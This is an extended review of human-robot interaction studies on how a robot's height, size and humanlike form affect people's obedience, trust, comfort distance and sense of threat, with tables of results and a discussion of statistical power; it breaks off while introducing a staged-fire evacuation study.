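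On two Sunday afternoons, two researchers in Sydney placed a large robot, a PR2, in front of a main exit of a public building. It blocked the path to the door and to the button that opens the door at weekends, but people could still get round it or use another exit 30 metres away. The people who met the robot had not signed up for an experiment, and the researcher watching them stayed out of sight, so there was no experimenter to defer to.

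In the first sessions, the robot held a sign saying that the exit was closed, turned to face whoever was nearest and told them in a low-pitched voice to use the other exit. Of 37 people, 29 (78 per cent) used the other exit. In the main sessions, the robot had no sign. If someone kept coming, it raised its torso and spread its arms, opening them faster when the person approached faster. Of 48 people, 29 (60 per cent) used the other exit.

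People rated the robot as more aggressive in the main sessions, at 2.35 on a five-point scale compared with 1.73. Nearly half of those who filled in the questionnaire named its arm movements as its most intimidating feature. People did not obey the robot more when it was taller and wider, although the same kind of expansive posture makes NAO seem more dominant. The fall in obedience from 78 to 60 per cent could be chance, since a test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.08. The missing sign may also explain part of the fall, because a sign suggests that someone responsible for the building has closed the door.

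The researchers expected people who obeyed the robot to rate it as more aggressive than those who did not, but they rated it slightly lower, at 2.28 against 2.44. The researchers conclude that people obeyed because they trusted the robot, not because it intimidated them. They also cite as evidence that obedient people felt safer, but the question asked how safe people felt on a scale whose top end meant "extremely unsafe", so some may have answered it the wrong way round. Obeying also took only a 30-metre walk, so some people may have complied even though they doubted the robot.

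### Robots that protest

A subordinate robot can also try to influence people by objecting to their orders. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) tested whether a humanlike body makes such objections more effective. They told students to command a robot to knock over towers of drinks cans. Before the task began, a humanlike NAO robot put the last can on the red tower and said how proud it was of its work. Thirteen students then commanded another NAO, and 14 commanded an iRobot Create, a wheeled robot without humanlike features that the researchers had altered to about the NAO's size.

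When a student ordered the robot to knock down the red tower, it objected that the other robot had just built the tower. After the second order, it pleaded that the builder had worked really hard. After the third, it said "Please, no!" and made sobbing noises. It obeyed the fourth order. A hidden operator ran the session.

Nine of the 13 students with the NAO had the tower knocked down, as did 11 of the 14 with the Create, which was not a significant difference. Students with the NAO were also no more likely to describe the robot as being like a person. The groups are as small as the Manitoba ones, and the humanlike robot had slightly more influence, if anything. The researchers matched the robots for size, so the result concerns only shape.

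When the researchers asked the students what it meant that the robot was "supposed to" obey, about half answered that someone had designed or programmed it to do so. Six of the seven who spared the tower gave a reason. Five of those mentioned the robot's distress or their own unease at forcing it, and the sixth had concluded that the robot would never do it. Most students seem to have decided whether to spare the tower by considering what a robot is for, and a minority by responding to what the robot did.

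### Where the body may still matter

Critics of this view can reply that most of the experiments used small robots, such as NAO, the Roomba and the Create, and so did not properly test the effect of a large body. Baxter, the main exception, stood beside a desk and coached people without moving much. In *Placing robots in positions of authority*, Cormier and colleagues limited their finding to "our particular robot", which people obeyed less than they obeyed a human. Young and Cormier later listed the effects of a robot's shape, size and voice among the questions still to explore.

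Much of the robot's authority also came from the laboratory setting. Participants had volunteered, signed a consent form and heard a researcher introduce the robot as the experimenter or coach. In the Manitoba and Polish studies, the robot had a script for overcoming their objections. When so much already pushes people to continue, a tall body can add little. A finding that the body made no difference in these conditions may therefore not hold for a robot that nobody has introduced.

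*Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004) suggests that the effect of a robot's body can depend on its role. The experiment varied how humanlike a robot looked and its status relative to the person working with it. People took more responsibility for the task when the robot looked like a machine than when it looked like a person, especially when the machine-like robot was their subordinate. If appearance and status interact in this way, a study that varies only the body may happen to use a role in which the body doesn't matter.

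The Sydney experiment comes closest to testing a large body in public, but every passer-by met the same PR2, so it cannot show how a smaller robot would have done at the same door. The researchers suggest repeating it with NAO and Pepper because they think the PR2's body can frighten people. Raising the PR2's telescoping spine in some sessions and lowering it in others would isolate the effect of height better than swapping robots.

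## Whether a humanlike shape raises trust or unease

In the obedience experiments, robots with faces and arms did not keep people working longer than robots without them. Human form may still change how much people like a robot, how far they trust it and how close they want it to be. Testing this requires holding size constant, which few experiments have done, and distinguishing humanoids from androids. People immediately recognise a humanoid, such as NAO or Pepper, as a machine, whereas an android copies a person as closely as possible, with silicone skin, hair and clothes.

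### Mori's curve

The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley in 1970 as a graph of people's liking for a robot against its human-likeness. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) notes that he drew it from personal experience and conjecture, without data. Liking is low for an industrial arm, rises as robots gain human features, peaks, then drops sharply into the valley for a robot that looks nearly human. It climbs to a second peak for a robot that nobody can tell from a person. Mori thought movement would exaggerate the curve, so an android should seem worse when it moves than when it stands still.

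Broadbent (2017), in *Interactions With Robots*, reviews several explanations for the drop. People may have evolved to feel revulsion at signs of disease or death, and Mori compared the uncanny feeling to dealing with a dead body. They may feel uneasy because they cannot decide whether they are looking at a person or a machine. Or they may react to a mismatch, such as lifelike eyes in artificial skin, because the human parts create expectations that the other parts break.

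A face that is halfway between artificial and real in every feature can help to separate the last two explanations, because it is hard to classify but its parts match. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay, whose work Broadbent reviews, found that faces that mixed real and computer-animated features seemed eerier than faces whose features all changed gradually together. This is better explained by mismatched features than by uncertainty about what the face is.

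In brain scans of 20 people, a region that helps people perceive actions was more active when they watched an android than when they watched a person or an obviously mechanical robot. Only the android looked human but moved like a machine. The scans suggest that the brain registered this mismatch, but they do not show that anyone found it unpleasant.

If mismatch is the cause, a human shape need not make people uneasy. A plastic humanoid that moves like a machine gives them little reason to expect a person. One very realistic feature on an otherwise mechanical robot would be more likely to unsettle people than a head and two arms.

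Researchers also disagree about whether the drop exists. In one experiment, a series of images changed a robot's face into a human one, and people found the middle images eeriest. In another, a series of faces from cartoonlike to realistic produced no dip in comfort. Broadbent attributes some of the disagreement to wording, because Mori's Japanese terms have no direct English translation. Researchers have asked about familiarity, comfort, threat, likeability and eeriness as if these were the same, but a face can be unfamiliar without being eerie. *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) also covers indirect measures, such as whether people avoid a figure and how long they look at it.

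### Liking across 49 studies

Mara and colleagues pooled 131 evaluations of robots by 3,556 people in 49 studies. Every study showed people a real robot, or a photograph or video of one, and used the Godspeed questionnaire's scales for anthropomorphism and likeability. The researchers left out drawings and computer blends of robots and people, partly because blending can leave visible "ghosting" in the image.

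They then looked for the curve that best predicted likeability from human-likeness, using an equation of this form:

likeability = a + bH + cH² + dH³

The equation relates liking to H, the average human-likeness score. It needs a cubed term so that the curve can turn twice, as Mori's does. Liking rose with human-likeness and levelled off about three quarters of the way along the scale, at roughly 4 out of 5. The coefficient of the cubed term, d, was −0.25, but a curve that rises, falls and rises again would need a positive d.

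This result does not refute Mori, because hardly any of the robots looked human enough to test the uncanny valley. The median human-likeness score was 2.61, the highest was 4.14, and very few exceeded 3.5. A third of the evaluations were of NAO. Liking levels off where the data run out, so the levelling is poor evidence that liking would fall for more humanlike robots. Mara and colleagues conclude that they can neither confirm nor reject the valley.

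Liking rises only modestly with human-likeness, which explained about 5 per cent of the variation in liking between samples. Which robot people had seen explained about 20 per cent of the variation in how humanlike they found it, but only 4 per cent of the variation in how much they liked it. Behaviour also had effects that Mori's graph leaves out. Robots that talked or made sounds scored 0.27 points higher for likeability than silent ones, although people did not find them significantly more humanlike. Moving robots seemed more humanlike than still ones, by 0.35 points, but people did not like them more. Movement did not change the shape of the curve, though only 19 of the evaluations were of still robots.

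The same people gave both scores, so someone who liked a robot may have rated it as more humanlike for that reason. The human-likeness score also covers the robot's overall impression, including its movement, and not just its shape. Most of the samples whose makeup the studies reported were students or university staff, and the median sample had only 21 people. Perugia and colleagues' finding that looking human does not make a robot cuter is another reason to doubt that shape alone has much effect on liking.

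### When size looks like human form

Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, tried to separate the effect of form from that of height. They compared the small humanoid NAO with PeopleBot, a wheeled robot about 1.5 metres tall that has shelves, cameras and grippers but no human shape. Each of 99 students watched a video of one of the robots describing its abilities to a seated student and chatting about college football. NAO stood on a table so that both robots reached the same height in the picture. Both had the same voice and script.

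The researchers expected students to attribute more human qualities to NAO than to PeopleBot. After the video, students ranked 14 traits by how well they fitted the robot. Seven were human qualities, such as thoughtful, sympathetic and jealous, and seven described behaviour, such as agile, energetic and muscular. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the human qualities ranked higher for PeopleBot.

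Crowell and colleagues suggest that NAO's small body may have made it seem like a toy, despite the table. If so, a researcher who ignored size would conclude that human form makes people see less humanity in a robot, when the cause was the humanoid's small size. Comparing a tall humanoid with a small wheeled robot could lead to the opposite mistake. Broadbent cites research in which height, bulk and walking on two legs affected how threatening or likeable robots seemed.

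Size is only a possible explanation, because no student saw a large humanoid or a small PeopleBot. The ranking method is another. A trait can move up a ranked list only if another moves down, so a student who thought NAO looked agile and active had to place "thoughtful" lower. PeopleBot may therefore have seemed more human because NAO's body looked livelier. On a separate checklist, where students could mark any number of adjectives, the robot's appearance had no significant effect on the human traits they chose. They attributed more human social qualities to a robot when the experimenter had told them that a person was controlling it from another room.

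### Distance from figures of the same height

*Body Space in Social Interactions* (Iachini, Coello and colleagues, 2014) used virtual reality to remove the difference in height. Thirty-six Italian students wore a headset and met four figures, each 175 centimetres tall: a man, a woman, a humanlike robot and a plain cylinder. A separate group of 20 people confirmed that the figures looked equally tall.

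Sometimes the figure moved towards the student at half a metre a second, and sometimes the student walked towards the figure. Students pressed a button either when the distance began to feel uncomfortable or when they thought they could touch the figure. The researchers subtracted each student's arm length from the result, so the distances are not comparable with those from most other experiments.

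| Figure | Average distance, both judgements combined |
|---|---|
| Cylinder | 64.6 cm |
| Robot | 46.1 cm |
| Man | 45.2 cm |
| Woman | 35.8 cm |

Students kept nearly 20 centimetres further from the cylinder than from the robot, and treated the robot much like the man. At a fixed height, human form seems to bring people closer. Iachini and colleagues think the robot's shape, unlike the cylinder's, prompted students to treat the encounter as social. A simpler possible explanation is that a cylinder has no front, so students could not tell where it was heading.

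The averages do not show one sign of unease. The robot was the only figure for which students' comfortable distance was greater than the distance at which they thought they could touch it. On the comfort judgement alone, the difference between the robot and the cylinder was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Students also kept the robot further away than the woman. The researchers suggest that people find the ambiguity of a machine with a human body disturbing. The robot's human form may have made it easier to approach than an object but less comfortable to stand beside than a person.

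### Humanlike robots that outperform people

Unease about a humanlike robot may depend more on how people see robots as a group than on the particular robot they meet. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) draws on research into how groups of people regard one another. Groups can feel threatened by rivals for jobs, resources or safety (realistic threat), or by an outside group that becomes hard to tell apart from their own (identity threat). A robot that looks like a person might prompt both.

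The researchers showed 311 adults in the United States a four-minute documentary-style film that included an interview with either the robot NAO or Geminoid HI-2, an android built to look like its engineer. They filmed the robots against a plain background so that both appeared about the same size. In half of the films, the robot and the narrator said that the new generation of robots could outperform people at tasks such as weightlifting, tennis and chess. In the other half, they said only that the robots could do these tasks. Participants then answered questions about robots in general on seven-point scales and rated their support for publicly funded robotics research on a ten-point scale.

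| What viewers heard | Robot shown | Realistic threat | Identity threat | Support for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots outperform people | Android | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Robots outperform people | NAO | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Robots can do the tasks | Android | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Robots can do the tasks | NAO | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

The android and NAO produced similar threat scores unless viewers heard that robots could outperform people. Among viewers who heard this, the android scored higher than NAO on both kinds of threat, by 0.63 and 0.91 points, or roughly half a standard deviation each. The claim did not make viewers of NAO feel any more threatened.

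The findings on research funding are less certain. Viewers who heard the stronger claim showed less support after seeing the android than after seeing NAO (p = 0.05), while those who didn't hear it showed slightly more (p = 0.07). People who felt more threatened supported research less, with correlations of −0.45 for realistic threat and −0.30 for identity threat.

In a pilot study, 85 people rated the two robots' physical abilities almost identically, which counts against the explanation that viewers disbelieved a toylike NAO that boasted of lifting weights. But Yogeeswaran and colleagues used only one android and one humanoid, which differ in many ways besides human-likeness. They suggest that future studies control for how friendly or repulsive a robot seems. Their scales also measured worry about robots as a group, so the results do not show that anyone would step back from Geminoid or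 reject its advice.

### Humanoids in the home

Most research on humanlike robots predates the adult-sized humanoids that companies now sell or plan to sell for housework. Radka, Layne and Cakmak at the University of Washington asked in *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance* (2025) whether people want such a robot or a machine built for one job. They used AI to make pictures of either a humanoid or a special-purpose device helping older people with eight tasks. Forty people in the United States and Britain chose between the two.

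| Task | Humanoid | Special-purpose robot | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 17 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Dressing | 22 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Medication | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Getting around | 9 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| Stairs | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Cooking | 17 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Laundry | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

When asked for an overall preference, 18 people chose a set of special-purpose robots, 15 chose one humanoid and seven accepted either. In a second study of 36 people, 58 per cent put special-purpose robots first overall. About a fifth found humanoids unacceptable overall, while 11 per cent found special-purpose robots unacceptable.

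Preferences depended more on the task than on the robot's shape. People clearly preferred special-purpose devices for medication, getting around, stairs and vacuuming, where the pictures showed familiar kinds of product such as a stairlift and a robot vacuum cleaner. The humanoid did better for dressing, cooking and laundry, where the alternative was an experimental robot arm. People may have preferred whichever machine they could most easily imagine working. They also called the humanoids bulky and too big for simple jobs, so their objections were partly about size.

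On a five-point scale, participants mostly agreed that they would feel safe with the humanoid and trust it to work reliably, except when it carried someone up or down stairs. However, they had been instructed to assume that the robots had been extensively tested and approved by the FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, and some cited this as their reason for trusting the robot. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence of how much trust the humanoid's body would inspire without that assurance.

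The humanoid's face also raised a worry about privacy. In the pictures it was a blank black panel, which reminded one participant of a security camera. For dressing, medication and stairs, people were significantly more concerned about privacy with the humanoid than with the special-purpose device. A featureless face avoids the near-human look that Mori warned about, but some people apparently find the blankness unsettling.

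Participants in the second study also saw photographs of nine real humanoids and named their three favourites and three least favourites. Tesla's Optimus was the most popular. Unitree's H1 was most often named as a least favourite, but ten people named it as a favourite. Some participants preferred the robots that looked most human, and others those that looked like machines. One person disliked 1X's NEO because it "looks like a human dressed as a robot". Participants were positive about NEO, Optimus and the humanoid Figure 02 when they saw them doing chores in company publicity.

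Radka and colleagues point out that a picture cannot convey what it is like to share a room with a moving, six-foot metal object. They also asked a panel of six people with disabilities at a 2025 workshop on caregiving robots. All six said they would not want a humanoid to help them with everyday tasks, and several mentioned safety. The panel was tiny, but its members had more at stake than the online participants, who had to imagine needing help.

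Few studies in this area have people meet current humanoids in person. The people who talked to the adult-sized humanoid Ameca did not also meet a less humanlike robot, so their comfort near it cannot be attributed to its human form.

### Trust, reliance and responsibility

Saying you trust a robot in a picture is very different from relying on one at work. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled the early research on what affects trust in robots, and *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021) extended it. The later meta-analysis groups the influences into those of the person, the robot and the setting. A robot's shape is therefore one influence among many, and Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite the 2011 analysis as evidence that another influence, the robot's ability, is important.

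Hinds, Roberts and Jones measured reliance directly in *Whose Job Is It Anyway*, and avoided the problem of size by dressing one robot in two ways. The humanlike version had a face, hair, arms and legs, and wore a denim shirt and a baseball cap. The machine-like version was an angular silver box. The same hidden operator moved and spoke for both versions, and played the human partner in a third version of the task. Written instructions told each of the 292 students that their partner was their supervisor, peer or subordinate.

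The student and partner collected parts for a company's remote-control devices. The student read items from a list, the partner said which drawer held them, and the student put them in a bin on the partner's tray. The researchers built five problems into the task, such as a drawer with too few connectors of the right colour. They scored how often students consulted the partner when it had better information, with 5 meaning high reliance.

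Students relied on the human partner most (4.73), followed by the humanlike robot (4.60) and the machine-like one (4.42). The difference between the robots was not significant (p = 0.18), but it was about a fifth of a standard deviation, and a difference that small could easily go undetected with fewer than a hundred students per robot. Scores so close to 5 also left little room for the robots to differ. Students relied on a robot supervisor no more than on a robot peer or subordinate.

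Students felt less responsible when they worked with a humanlike robot than with a machine-like one. On a seven-point scale, they rated their own responsibility at 4.64 with the humanlike robot and 5.02 with the machine-like one, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. They felt most responsible, at 5.24, when the machine-like robot was their subordinate. They also gave the humanlike robot more credit for success but blamed both robots equally for errors. Students who worked with a real person rated their responsibility at 4.81, slightly higher than with the humanlike robot, so their sense of responsibility did not fall steadily as the partner became more human.

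Students blamed robot supervisors more for mistakes than they blamed robot peers or subordinates (3.83 against 3.07 and 3.13), and they gave the supervisors less credit. The researchers suspect that students resented a supervisor with no special skill.

Reliance and responsibility were almost unrelated in this experiment, with a correlation of −0.06. Liking, trust and reliance also need to be measured separately. The pooled ratings suggest that people like a robot slightly more when it seems more humanlike, at least while it is still plainly a machine. None of these studies shows that human form by itself makes people trust a robot more, and the best test of reliance found no clear difference.

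The effect on responsibility is the one most likely to lead to overtrust. Hinds and colleagues argue that people who feel responsible consider more options and are less likely to give a robot work it cannot do, so they recommend a machine-like appearance for robots that may be unreliable. But they measured reliance only when the robot knew more than the student, so consulting it was sensible. The experiment does not show whether students would also have followed the humanlike robot more often when it was wrong.

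## Why studies of robot height disagree

Experiments on robot height seem to contradict one another. A taller telepresence robot gave a team leader more influence, a taller service table got fewer answers to its questionnaire, and in other experiments height made no difference. People may respond differently to different robots, or the experiments may have been too different for anyone to expect matching results. The table lists eight of them. For the only one not described so far, Hiroi, Nakayama and colleagues (2012) built a robot of continuously adjustable height and had 18 people talk with it (*Effect of Robot Height on Comfortableness of Spoken Dialog*).

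| Study | Heights | Form | Setting | People | Outcome | Effect of greater height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroi and Ito (2009) | 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 m | mobile robots | in person | 19 | anxiety, distance | more anxiety, tendency to more distance |
| Hiroi and colleagues (2012) | adjustable | talking robot | in person | 18 | comfort in conversation | best height is below eye level |
| Rae's telepresence experiment | 1.04, 1.44 m (top of screen) | screen on a stand | seated, in person | 40 | influence on a joint decision | more influence, for leaders only |
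| Joosse and colleagues | 0.78, 1.63 m | two wheeled models | standing, in person | 80 | perceived safety | slightly less safe |
| Rajamohan and colleagues | 0.58, 1.33, 1.65 m | NAO and PR2 | standing, in person | 40 | distance | more distance |
| Stein and colleagues | 0.55, 1.60 m | NAO | online photographs | 204 | perceived dominance | none |
| Haney and colleagues | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 m | cart | standing, virtual reality | 56 | fear, trust | none |
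| Faber and colleagues | 0.95, 1.32 m | service table | seated, in person | 44 | questions answered | fewer answers |

### Height relative to the person's eyes

The people who talked with the adjustable robot were most comfortable when it was lower than their eyes. Their comfort fell when its height moved 20 centimetres away from that point, which suggests that a robot can be too short for conversation as well as too tall. Faber and colleagues report that Hiroi and Ito (2016) similarly found that people preferred to talk with a short robot that did not reach their eye level. *Co-Robots as Care Robots* (2020) describes a usability study in which people's attitude to Lio, a care robot with a jointed arm, improved as soon as its highest point was below their eyes.

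Studies of robot height may disagree partly because some test standing people and others test seated people. Neef (2023) cites two experiments with robots 1.2 and 1.4 metres tall. Syrdal and colleagues found that standing people had no preference between the two heights, while Koay and colleagues found that seated people preferred the shorter robot. Both robots are well below a standing person's eyes. But if a seated person's eyes are 119 centimetres from the floor, as Rae arranged in the telepresence experiment, the shorter robot is level with them and the taller one is 21 centimetres above. The two preference experiments were separate, so something other than posture could also explain the difference.

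A robot's height relative to a person explains the person's comfort better than it explains the distance they keep from the robot. Obaid and colleagues had the 58-centimetre NAO robot walk towards 22 people, each of whom stood for some approaches and sat cross-legged for others. NAO was nearer eye level when people sat, so if relative height determined distance, they should have stopped it further away. They stopped it about 10 centimetres closer, although the difference was not significant. Their own height made no significant difference either. Lehmann and colleagues suspected that results with NAO on the floor might be misleading because it is so small there, but people stood about as far from it when it was on a raised platform. Neither experiment tested a robot above the person's eye level.

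Eye level also cannot reconcile the two experiments that conflict most directly. The top of Rae's screen was 15 centimetres below the participant's eyes on the short robot and 25 above them on the tall one. Faber's students also sat down. If their eyes were at the height Rae used, the short table was 24 centimetres below them and the tall one 13 centimetres above. Both experiments would then have compared a robot below eye level with one above it, yet the lower robot weakened a leader in Rae's experiment and got more help in Faber's. The better explanation is still that one robot was used to lead a team and the other to ask a favour.

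### A robot in the room, on a screen or in a headset

The experiments with Stein's photographs and Haney's virtual cart are the only two in the table that found no effect of height, and the only two without a real robot. Perhaps height matters only when the robot and the person are in the same room.

In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, Bainbridge, Hart and Kim (2011) had people move books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on video. According to Jimenez and Kano (2014), people readily greeted and cooperated with the robot in both cases, but when it was in the room they were more likely to carry out an unusual instruction and gave it more personal space. The experiment did not vary height, but it shows that studies using pictures or video can underestimate both compliance and the distance people keep. The researchers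 treated the unusual instruction as a test of trust, though some people may have followed it because refusing a robot in the same room was awkward.

The embodiment hypothesis holds that a physical body has a measurable effect on social interaction. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019), a review, notes that the benefit of a body is less obvious for most social robots, which do not need to move objects to do their work. Physical presence can even be a disadvantage. Kennedy cites an experiment by Powers and colleagues in which people remembered less of a conversation with a real robot than of one with a virtual robot, perhaps because the real robot's novelty distracted them.

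Another experiment is relevant to many claims that physical bodies build trust, but its result is hard to interpret. Rae, Takayama and Mutlu's *In-body Experiences* (2013) studied 29 pairs of people, with the partners in cities about 2,000 miles apart. One partner showed the other round a small "museum" of objects over a video call. The remote partner appeared either on a tablet that the guide carried or on a 156-centimetre-tall telepresence robot driven by either the guide or the remote partner.

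The researchers measured trust with a game. In each round, two players each received 30 tokens to keep or put into a shared pool. Kept tokens doubled, while pooled tokens tripled and the players split them equally. Each player earned 90 if both pooled everything and 60 if both kept everything. If one kept everything and the other pooled everything, the first earned 105 and the second earned 45. The researchers took a rise in earnings from before the tour to after it as a gain in trust.

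With the guide in control, earnings rose by an average of 38 tokens per person with the robot and 3 with the tablet (p = 0.021). The robot's advantage came from the remote partners, who saw the museum through its camera. They gained 55 tokens with the robot and lost 50 with the tablet. The guides, who were looking at the robot, gained only 20 tokens with it and 56 with the tablet. Players can also earn more by exploiting a partner, so we cannot tell from a player's earnings whom that player trusted. When the remote partner drove the robot, average earnings fell by 24 tokens. None of the questionnaire scales showed a significant effect. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people trust someone more when a physical body stands in front of them.

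People sometimes react more strongly to a virtual robot than to a real one. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, ten factory workers squeezed a trigger to show how threatened they felt as a driverless vehicle steered round them. On the closest path, they used the trigger in 90 per cent of virtual runs and 75 per cent of real ones. They rated virtual encounters 0.7 points less safe on a five-point scale, and said the virtual vehicle seemed nearer and faster. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Li, van Almkerk and colleagues in which people let a real robot come closer than a virtual one.

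A robot's delay in stopping could also make people seem to tolerate real robots at closer range than they actually do, unless researchers correct for it. *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling* (2024) compared the distances people preferred from a real robot and from a computer image of it. The real robot took a second to halt after the person's stop gesture, while the image stopped almost at once.

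Dallas and colleagues report that Plomin and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between virtual reality, a screen and a real robot, and that differences in distance shrank as people continued. In Dallas's own experiment, 28 people guarded computer servers with the help of patrol robots, either on a real campus or in a screen-based copy of it. Workload differed significantly between the two, and interviews suggested that people also planned differently and trusted the robots differently.

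The use of photographs is a reasonable explanation of Stein's result, since a photograph gives only a rough sense of a robot's scale and the viewer doesn't share a room with the robot. Virtual reality is a poorer explanation of Haney's result, because if it makes robots seem closer and more threatening, a tall virtual cart should have frightened people more than a real one. Haney's result is more likely due to the cart never driving straight at the person.

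### Height mixed with shape

Joosse and Rajamohan each used different models for their short and tall robots, so shape varied along with height. Others had studied robots about a metre tall and robots of nearly human height only separately, so Neef compared the two. The shorter was a box-shaped transport robot from Bosch, 105 centimetres tall, and the taller was Beam, a 159-centimetre telepresence robot with a screen on a stand. These robots also differ in shape, so either height or shape could cause a difference in how people respond to them.

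Neef's comparison of Beam with and without a human face on its screen is more informative. People thought closer distances were appropriate when a face appeared. Earlier, Syrdal and colleagues had found that people kept further from a robot with an artificial humanlike face than from the same robot without one. Since a face can bring people closer or push them back without any change in height, a tall robot's head may account for part of the apparent effect of its height.

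Changing the height of a single robot is better, but it still changes other things. Faber's extra module made the table bulkier, Rae's longer stand moved the speaker's face, and Stein's enlargement made every part of NAO bigger, including its hands. Designers who apply the results will need to know which of these changes people reacted to. Faber and colleagues suggest that the effect of height may depend on how humanlike a robot is. Testing that requires an experiment that varies both. Walters' robots did vary in both, but their heights differed by only 20 centimetres.

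### What the researchers measured

Much of the disagreement in the table disappears when the results are grouped by outcome. In every in-person experiment that measured comfort, anxiety, safety or distance, the results favoured the shorter robot or one below eye level, though some of the differences were weak. Faber's students also reported more discomfort with the tall table. The remaining disagreement is about influence, and it comes from two experiments, Rae's and Faber's.

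Neef tested how much the choice of measure matters. People stood in a hallway while a robot came towards them and stopped 50 to 110 centimetres away, or passed 20 to 60 centimetres to one side. After each encounter they rated their discomfort, how safe they felt, whether the robot moved as they expected, how acceptable its movement was and whether it came too close. Researchers could plausibly use any of these ratings to find an "appropriate" distance, but the ratings gave significantly different results. Two laboratories could recommend different distances for the same robot because one asked about safety and the other about comfort. Many researchers also rely on a single question, which makes their results less reliable.

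Height can affect one outcome but not another. Faber and colleagues report that people in Walters' research saw tall humanoids as more conscientious and short ones as more neurotic, but height made no significant difference to how close they let a robot come. Gao and colleagues found a similar split when they tested room size. Of 41 people, 36 said the humanoid's closeness felt more constraining in the narrow room, but stopping distances did not detectably change.

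### Small groups

Faber and colleagues had 22 people in each group. The smallest true difference that an experiment of this size will usually detect follows from a short calculation. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. With two groups of 22, chance alone gives the measured difference between their averages a standard error of √(2/22), or about 0.30 standard deviations. A result counts as significant if the difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen four times in five, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

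(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/22) ≈ 0.85 standard deviations

A difference of 0.85 standard deviations is large enough that the average person in one group would score higher than about 80 per cent of the other group. Rae's telepresence experiment had ten people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

A null result from a small experiment is weak evidence that height has no effect. If a taller body changed people's answers by half a standard deviation, an experiment with 22 people per group would miss the effect more than three times in five. If the true difference were 0.3 standard deviations, it would miss it about five times in six. Even a measured difference of zero would be compatible with a true effect of up to about 0.6 standard deviations favoring either the tall robot or the short one. Stein's null result is stronger evidence because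 about a hundred people saw each size, enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations four times in five.

Significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the effect. With 22 people per group, a difference must be about 0.6 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.3, every significant result in the right direction will be at least about twice the true size. Faber's difference in the number of answers was about 0.6, right at the threshold. If that is also the true value, an exact repeat would reach significance only about half the time, and two laboratories using the same robots and methods would disagree about half the time on whether the difference was significant.

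Chance of this kind explains why one experiment finds an effect and another does not. It is much less likely to produce a significant result in the opposite direction to a real effect. But if height has no effect at, all, a false positive can go in either direction, and testing more outcomes makes one more likely. With five independent outcomes and no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is about 23 per cent.

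Studies would detect differences more reliably if they had more participants or if each person met every robot. People differ widely in how far they stand from a robot, and comparing each person with themselves removes most of that variation. In Lehmann's experiment, the standard deviation was 11.3 centimetres between people but only 4.9 between one person's visits. With that much variation, two separate groups of 22 could reliably detect a difference in distance of about 10 centimetres, whereas 22 people who each met both robots could detect about 4. Raising the PR2 in Rajamohan's study increased men's distance by 8 centimetres. A study with two separate groups of 22 would miss a difference of that size about one time in three, but one in which the same 22 people met both robots would almost always detect it. Gao and colleagues calculated that they needed only 34 people to detect a medium-sized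 effect because everyone met the robot in every arm position and both rooms. Detecting an effect of that size with two separate groups takes about 64 people in each.

A drawback of having people meet a short robot and then a tall one is that they can guess what the experiment is about. Faber's students each met only one table and never mentioned its height as a reason for helping, so they are unlikely to have guessed.

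### First meetings with students

Most of these experiments record how young people react to a robot in the first few minutes. Faber's participants were undergraduates with an average age of 24, and about 70 per cent were women. Hiroi and Ito's 19 participants were all men. Gao's participants came from a university community and had an average age of 25, and two thirds had never interacted directly with a robot. Age, sex and experience may all affect how people perceive a tall robot, so differences between samples can be mistaken for effects of the robots.

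Reactions also change quickly. Over four short trials, Obaid's participants let NAO come closer or moved closer to it, and those who had met a robot before tended to leave less space from the start. Part of the effect of height may come from unfamiliarity, which would fade for a nurse who passes the same tall robot every day. Faber and colleagues did not test whether the table's height still mattered after the first encounter.

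People who work around heavy machines may also react differently. The ten workers who met the driverless vehicle worked for a German forklift maker. Half were 50 or older, and four had considerable experience with such vehicles. When they designed their own path for the vehicle in virtual reality, they generally wanted it to pass 1.5 to 2 metres away, measured from the vehicle's centre. The researchers recruited workers because students' backgrounds are so different, but they did not test students with the same vehicle.

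## Whether a robot's body makes people follow wrong advice

Larger experiments could show whether people comply more with a tall robot, but not whether they were wrong to comply. In several well-known experiments, many people followed a robot even though they had good reason to doubt it. Most of these experiments used a single robot, so they show that people overtrust robots, but not that a robot's size or shape is the cause.

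### A guide robot in a staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire in an office building. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the set-up. The researchers asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a brightly coloured robot to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. Some volunteers saw it go straight to the room. Others saw it enter the wrong room and circle twice. In several sessions it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

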